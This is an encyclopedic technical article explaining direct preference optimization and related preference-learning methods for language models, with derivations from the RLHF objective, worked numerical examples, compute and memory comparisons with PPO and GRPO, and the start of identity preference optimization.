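# Direct Preference Optimization and Other Offline Preference-Learning Algorithms

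## Background: preference data, reward models and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an algorithm for training a language model on recorded judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. RLHF fits a separate scoring model to the judgements, has the language model write new responses, and reinforces the ones that score well. DPO trains the language model on the recorded pairs with an ordinary supervised loss, so it needs neither the scoring model nor new responses. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and answering in single-turn dialogue.

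Many variants of DPO followed. A direct preference method is any algorithm that, like DPO, trains a language model on preference data with a supervised loss and no separate reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert attributes DPO's influence mostly to the fact that it takes less computing power than reinforcement learning and is easier to get working. Researchers still disagree about how much a model loses by learning from a fixed set of responses.

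### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write this as

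$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy.

The product of many token probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately, so implementations add log-probabilities instead. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and a natural log-probability of about −1.02. Since no probability exceeds 1, no logarithm exceeds zero, and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If each token has probability 0.8, a 10-token response has a log-probability of about −2.2 and a 100-token response has one of about −22.3.

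A long response is far less probable than a short one even when each of its tokens was an equally natural choice. A loss that compares the raw log-probabilities of two responses therefore partly compares their lengths. Comparing the same response under two models removes this automatic decline with length, because the difference in log-probability can go up or down at each token, though its size can still grow with length.

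### From demonstrations to preferences

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example responses by raising the log-probability of each token in them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set the pattern that most later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which together with prompts from users of OpenAI's API gave about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The fine-tuned models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings, so a model can evidently get worse at predicting reference answers while getting better at writing answers that people like.

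SFT also cannot learn from bad answers, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other dispreferred ($y_l$, for "loser"). As Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who did not produce any of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Labelers in both groups therefore disagreed on more than a fifth of judgements, and any method that learns from pairs has to cope with this inconsistency.

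### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

The usual way to turn noisy choices into something a model can learn is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability of preferring the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities as they were.

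A probability of 0.73 is a weaker preference than it may sound, because two labelers who each choose independently with that probability would agree on only about 61% of such pairs. If every InstructGPT comparison had been equally hard, the observed agreement of 72.6% would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and some of the disagreement surely comes from people wanting different things, which a single hidden reward cannot represent.

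A reward model is a network trained to estimate these rewards. Its builders typically take a language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs one number for the whole response. They then fit it to the preference pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the score of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. A margin of 1 costs about 0.31, a margin of zero 0.69, and a margin of −1, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, 1.31. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently gets wrong. It never quite stops pushing on the others, since the loss approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit.

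### Reward with a penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as high as possible. RLHF stops short of that and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy writes, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.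 If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, the log-ratio is about 2.3, and a beta of 0.05 reduces that response's reward by about 0.12.

The penalty is needed mainly because a reward model is trained mostly on responses from the SFT model, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's output close to the samples the reward model was trained on. Without some restraint, the policy learns to produce text that scores well but reads badly. This is over-optimization, a fall in true quality as training pushes the policy further toward a learned reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists symptoms that include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning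 that a reader can follow but that reaches a badly wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty: it keeps responses varied by preventing the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

Practice fits the first explanation fairly well. A reward model that is harder to exploit needs a weaker penalty, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a beta of 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter ones, because only the runs with the larger models benefited from a lighter penalty. Lambert also observes that many developers have dropped the penalty entirely when training reasoning models against rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

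### Maximizing the objective by sampling: PPO and GRPO

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the reward of a sampled response is not directly differentiable with respect to the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples responses from the policy, scores them, and compares each result with the prediction of a second trained network, the value function. This network estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It clips the change in each token's probability, typically once it passes a set ratio, to keep one batch of samples from changing the policy too much.

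*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work) and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of including it in the rewards.

PPO in its usual form needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. GRPO needs three, or two when a program does the scoring. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Lambert notes that a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training, so that only the policy has to be in memory during training. DPO also doesn't generate text during training.

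### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

Offline training uses a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy generates responses as training proceeds, and a person or a model judges them. DPO in its original form is offline, and PPO is online.

*DeepSeekMath* compares offline and online versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes answers to mathematics problems, the trainer discards the incorrect ones, and the model learns from the rest. The offline version sampled all its answers from the initial SFT model, while the online version sampled them from the current policy. The two performed about equally well early in training, when the policy still closely resembled the SFT model, but the online version later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to the growing difference between the policy's outputs and the SFT model's.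 The experiment used a single model of 1.3 billion parameters and no preference pairs, so it illustrates the harm of training on stale data but doesn't establish how large that harm is for DPO.

Whether data is on-policy is a separate matter, and it depends on who wrote the responses. On-policy data comes from the model under training or a recent copy of it; off-policy data comes from anywhere else. An offline dataset can be on-policy, at least at the outset. For Tülu 3, an openly documented model of 2024, the developers included responses from the model they were about to train in a larger pool from other models, and then fixed the dataset. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, went the other way, as Lambert recounts: they took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B, a fairly large model, and dispreferred ones from its much smaller sibling Qwen 3 0.6B, so that neither side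 of a pair came from the model under training. On-policy data also ages, since every update moves the policy a little away from the model that wrote it. (Usage varies in the literature. Winata and colleagues apply the on-policy and off-policy labels only within online methods.)

### Yardsticks

Most experiments on preference training report one of two kinds of score. In the first, a strong language model acts as judge. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, and for each one the judge chooses between the tested model's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 harder prompts, drawn from a public site where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and the judge scores the answers out of ten.

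AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all rely on a language model as the judge. Lambert reports that models such as GPT-4 are biased toward longer answers and toward answers that resemble their own. This is especially a problem for preference training because the same sort of model often labels the training pairs, so a policy can learn the judge's biases in training and then score higher on the benchmark because of them. AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would have been had both answers been equally long, but it doesn't correct for other differences in style. Arena-Hard's original scoring doesn't adjust for length. MT-Bench is small and its scores cluster near the top of the scale, so it doesn't separate good models well.

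The second kind of score comes from problems with one right answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. Scoring does not depend on a judge's taste, but neither test measures clarity or usefulness, and a model can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. GSM8K has also become too easy to show much improvement from a better training method. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that a model with only seven billion parameters scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. The larger worry with MATH is that its problems and solutions have been public for years and may be in models' training data.

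### Kinds of evidence

The case for or against a direct preference method draws on several kinds of evidence. A derivation shows which policy a loss would produce given unlimited data and perfect optimization, provided that its assumptions hold, often including the Bradley–Terry model. Statistical theory shows how far from the best policy a learner may end up with finite data, and which gaps in a dataset no loss can repair. Measurements taken during training, for example of the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses, can expose a mechanism without showing whether the finished model is worse. Controlled experiments, which change one ingredient and hold the others fixed, are the best guide to cause and effect, but only within the range of model sizes, datasets and tuning effort tested. The published recipes of released models show what well-funded teams chose at full scale,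 but those teams usually changed the data, the starting model and the algorithm together, so a good result seldom shows how much the loss contributed.

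## Deriving direct preference optimization from the reinforcement-learning objective

DPO starts from an earlier result. For a known reward function, the RLHF objective has an exact solution that can be written as a formula, although nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to find the reward function that would make a given policy optimal, and then fitted that reward function to the preference pairs.

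### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the RLHF objective for this prompt is one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ brings both terms under one logarithm:

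$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be $-\beta$ times a KL divergence. Its values don't generally add up to 1, however. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

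and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

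Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With a beta of 1, the multipliers are 2.718, 1 and 0.368. The products are 1.359, 0.3 and 0.074, and their sum, $Z$, is 1.733.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Optimal probability, beta 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
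| Optimal probability, beta 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

The average reward is 0.30 under the reference model, 0.74 under the optimal policy at a beta of 1, and 0.91 at a beta of 0.5. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model, from 0.19 to 0.43. As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy writes A every time, and as beta grows, the optimal policy returns to the reference model.

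The sum in $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by sampling instead of calculating it.

### From the policy back to the reward, and to a loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

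The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, still contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels under the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards.

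The example confirms this. At a beta of 1, the optimal policy is 4.53 times as likely to write A as B, and the reference model is 1.67 times as likely. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 2.718, whose logarithm is 1, the true difference in reward. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy's ratio is 12.3. Dividing by 1.67 gives 7.39, whose logarithm is 2, and multiplying that by beta gives 1 again.

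With a smaller beta, the policy must therefore move further from the reference model to express the same preference. At a beta of 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, a reward difference of 1 requires the odds between two responses to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small per-token changes can produce this factor in 100-token responses, if each token of one response becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the other about 5% less likely.

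Substituting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a preference in terms of two policies and nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and chose the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. The implicit reward of the policy in training is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

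and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. It has no explicit KL term, and DPO training doesn't need to measure the KL divergence. Instead, beta and the reference probabilities inside the margin restrain the policy. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes DPO as stepping toward exactly the solution that beta sets for the dataset. That is true of the ideal optimum, but a real run may stop well short of it or end up elsewhere.

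Disagreement among labelers keeps the ideal margin finite. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time, the expected loss on this pair is lowest, at 0.58, when the margin is 1, because a larger margin would add more loss on the labels favoring B than it would remove on the labels favoring A. If every label on a pair favors the same response, no finite margin minimizes the loss. Identity preference optimization addresses this problem.

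### The gradient

The derivative of $\log \sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

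Training moves the parameters against this gradient. One term raises the probability of the preferred response, and the other lowers the probability of the dispreferred one. Because both probabilities depend on the same parameters, the combined update can have a different effect, and in practice both may fall.

The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. Training normally starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, and one with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.007. (In an appendix of the DPO paper Rafailov and colleagues swap the two responses inside this weight, apparently by mistake; the main text has them the right way round.)

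The weight depends on how much the responses' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not on how likely the responses are now. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the dispreferred one 0.1, and training changes these to 0.004 and 0.05. With a beta of 1, the margin is then 2.1 and the weight has fallen to 0.11, although the policy is still more than twelve times as likely to write the dispreferred response as the preferred one.

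Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the weight matters by also training a model without it. This baseline, which they call unlikelihood, raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless.

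Their explanation is that nothing limits the second half of the loss. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss by making a dispreferred response even less likely, whatever that does to the rest of the language model. In DPO, the weight on each example's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference model. The two published samples are good evidence that training needs some limit of this kind, but they don't show that the logistic weight is better than other possible limits.

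### Why the language model is "secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and Lambert thinks readers often miss its point. DPO still fits a reward model to the preference pairs, but it needs no separate reward network or later reinforcement-learning stage, because the policy being trained is already the optimal policy for the fitted reward.

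Most reward functions can't be written exactly as a log-ratio between two language models. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 for responses A, B and C, for example, would require probabilities that add up to far more than 1. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by treating two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since $f(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies every term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes it. A learner therefore only needs to recover some reward function equivalent to the true one.

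Their Theorem 1 shows that each class contains a member of the form $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this member. It is the only one of this form, because adding $f(x)$ to it would multiply all the policy's probabilities by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and they would then sum to 1 only if $f(x)$ were zero. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the rewards 1, 0 and −1 and the rewards 101, 100 and 99 both give implicit rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55.

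A DPO-trained model can therefore be used to compare responses to the same prompt. It is much less reliable for comparing responses across prompts, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ differs between prompts. An implicit reward of 0.45 on an easy question and 0.2 on a hard one doesn't imply that the first answer had the higher original reward.

Rafailov and colleagues also use this constant to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting a constant, or baseline, for each prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, but without a suitable baseline, gradient estimates from sampled responses can be very noisy. PPO has to train a value function to supply the baseline, which can be difficult, whereas the DPO reward doesn't need one. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on algebra, not on an experiment that isolates the effect.

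### Credit for individual tokens

The derivation so far treats a response as a single choice, while PPO works token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again in the second setting. A state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action $a_t$ is the next token, and each token may earn a reward of its own. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable value of future reward minus future KL penalty from state $s$. The optimal policy then satisfies

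$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit reward of one token. It is positive when the token's immediate reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state. When the implicit rewards are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel and the final value is zero, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. This starting value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. It depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the comparison as before and leaves the same DPO loss. In this reading, the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into token probabilities, act as the Q-function $Q^*$ of the title, which gives the total future value of each possible next token.

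The three-response example shows how this divides credit. Suppose A and B begin with the same token and C begins with a different one. The reference model writes the shared token with probability 0.8, and the optimal policy at a beta of 1 writes it with probability 0.958, so the token's implicit reward is 0.18. The tokens that then separate A from B have implicit rewards of 0.27 and −0.73. Adding the shared token's 0.18 gives 0.45 for A and −0.55 for B, which match the earlier figures. The shared token's implicit reward is positive because the token usually leads to the best response and never to the worst, even though the original rewards applied only to whole responses.

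To test whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly to individual tokens, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and scored each token of a correct summary about a job offer. They then changed the salary offered from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The per-token scores changed mainly at the false details. This is only qualitative evidence, and they present it as such. With finite data, many ways of dividing a total among tokens fit the same preferences, and the loss does not favor the division a person would choose.

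They also ran a more quantitative test with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and continues the most probable ones. For an ideal DPO policy, searching for probable text should amount to searching for high-reward text. On 256 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five candidates improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more candidates produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. These results are consistent with searching over a learned reward and eventually over-optimizing it, but beam search can also affect length and quality in models without DPO training.

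Other researchers built on the token-level reading in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which uses a DPO-trained model to estimate the reward of each token. Their argument also requires assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards. This is less plausible for responses such as proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate.

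### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under certain conditions, one of which is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards reproduces their choices, and the implicit reward can at best approximate them. RLHF makes the same assumption when it fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, so this alone is no reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

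The reference model must also give every relevant response some probability. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a response exactly zero probability, so in practice the problem is good responses that start out extremely unlikely.

Another condition is that the policy can represent the optimum, $\pi^*$. The derivation allows each response's probability to take any value, but changing a neural network's parameters to adjust one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others. When no setting of the parameters gives $\pi^*$, DPO and RLHF may produce different policies, because DPO measures error on the recorded pairs and RLHF measures performance on the policy's own responses.

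Finally, there must be enough data, and the comparisons must cover the responses that matter. Suppose C is the worst of three responses, but the dataset compares only A with B. A policy that assigns probabilities of 0.0082 to A, 0.0018 to B and 0.99 to C has the correct margin on every recorded pair and therefore the lowest possible loss, even though it nearly always writes C. Training from the reference model may never reach this policy, but the loss alone doesn't rule it out. Later sections test each of these four assumptions.

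### One training step

DPO needs little code. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents a widely used open-source implementation that takes a dataset of prompts with preferred and dispreferred responses. If the user names no reference model, the program uses the policy as it was before training. For each pair, it appends each response to the prompt, runs the policy on the two resulting sequences, and sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens in each. It also needs the same two sums from the reference model, for a total of four per pair.

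Suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −42 for the preferred response and −57 for the dispreferred one, and the reference model's are −43 and −55. The log-ratios are 1 and −2. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.2, the margin is 0.3, and the loss is 0.55. The training program averages the loss over the batch and updates only the policy. Hugging Face's trainer also logs the implicit rewards, the margin, and the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

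Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of one millionth, reached gradually over the first 150 steps. They raised beta to 0.5 for summarization. When the model that wrote the responses was not available, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the source of the data. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that people did not find the data and settings that made DPO work well until about the fall of 2023.

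Computing the reference model's scores before training requires storing only two numbers per pair (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024) reports using this method to train a 70-billion-parameter model, with separate passes for preferred and dispreferred responses to reduce peak memory further. Storing the scores makes training somewhat less flexible because it fixes the reference model for the whole run (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

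Estimates of the memory saved by removing the reference model differ widely. Lambert puts it at about half of peak usage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which needs room for gradients and optimizer state, and only 2 for a frozen one. By those figures, DPO would go from 20 bytes per parameter to 18, a saving of a tenth. Lambert's estimate would be right if only the weights took up memory, but it looks too high for full fine-tuning.

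The memory saving compared with PPO is larger. The survey puts PPO's four models, two of them in training, at 40 bytes per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 280 gigabytes with PPO, compared with about 140 for DPO with the reference model still loaded. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a study of ways to reduce PPO's memory use, excluded full fine-tuning with PPO from its experiments because of the "extreme cost".

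DPO also needs less arithmetic per token than PPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) estimates that for a model with $P$ parameters and a batch of $T$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2PT$ operations and a full training pass about $6PT$. By its count, a PPO step takes $16PT$ operations, excluding response generation. The policy and the value function each need a training pass, plus a forward pass to record their initial outputs. A reward model and a reference model of the same size would bring the total to $20PT$. The same arithmetic gives $8PT$ for DPO, or $6PT$ per step if the reference scores are already stored.

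## Deterministic preferences and identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what happens to the policy when every label on a pair favors the same response, so that no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss. If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match that preference probability of 1 only if A's reward exceeds B's by an infinite amount. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and an infinite difference divided by $\beta$ is still infinite, so B's probability goes to zero whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 100.

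Nearly certain preferences cause a milder form of the same problem. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer A, the DPO optimum satisfies a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use to simulate perfect training:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

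At a beta of 1, the last factor is 4 when 80% of people prefer A, 99 when 99% do, and 999 when 99.9% do. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement therefore multiplies the policy's odds by about 10, while going from an even split to 80% multiplies them by only 4.

### One label per pair

People are rarely unanimous, but most preference datasets don't record their disagreement. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority either use a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, a single rater will pick A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the dataset will show 100% agreement in either case. Even three independent raters would all agree 52% of the time. When every recorded preference is unanimous, DPO's ideal policy gives each recorded loser a probability of zero, including any that most people would have chosen.

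However, a language model fits all the pairs with the same parameters. Similar pairs with opposite labels produce opposing updates, so the model may learn something close to the average preference before it starts to memorize individual labels. The risk should therefore grow with the number of passes over the data.

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same kind of loss, so a perfect fit would require infinite rewards there too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Because RLHF's learned rewards stay finite, the KL penalty can still keep its policy close to the reference model. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and a learned reward difference of 3, the optimal policy produces the preferred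 response with probability 0.95 at a beta of 1 and 0.73 at a beta of 3.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and stopping a DPO run early also keeps the implicit rewards finite. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), which trains the policy to match an explicit reward model, offers some indirect support. The method performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. But biased labels are a different problem from scarce ones, so the result doesn't show that underfitting is what helps.

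### The PsiPO objective

To find a remedy that needs no reward model, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote a more general objective, called ΨPO (PsiPO):

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\tau$ (tau) has the same role as beta. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function.

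Choosing $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds, recovers RLHF and DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change the optimal policy.

The problem arises because the log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the same two changes add 0.1 and 0.009. The policy maximizes the probability that its response beats one drawn from $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. Since this probability can't exceed 1, no preference is strong enough to overwhelm the penalty. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

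### Deriving the IPO loss

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $p^*(y \succ \mu)$, the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$, in place of the reward. Define the log-ratio margin as

$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

This is DPO's margin before multiplication by beta. At the optimum it satisfies

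$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}.$$

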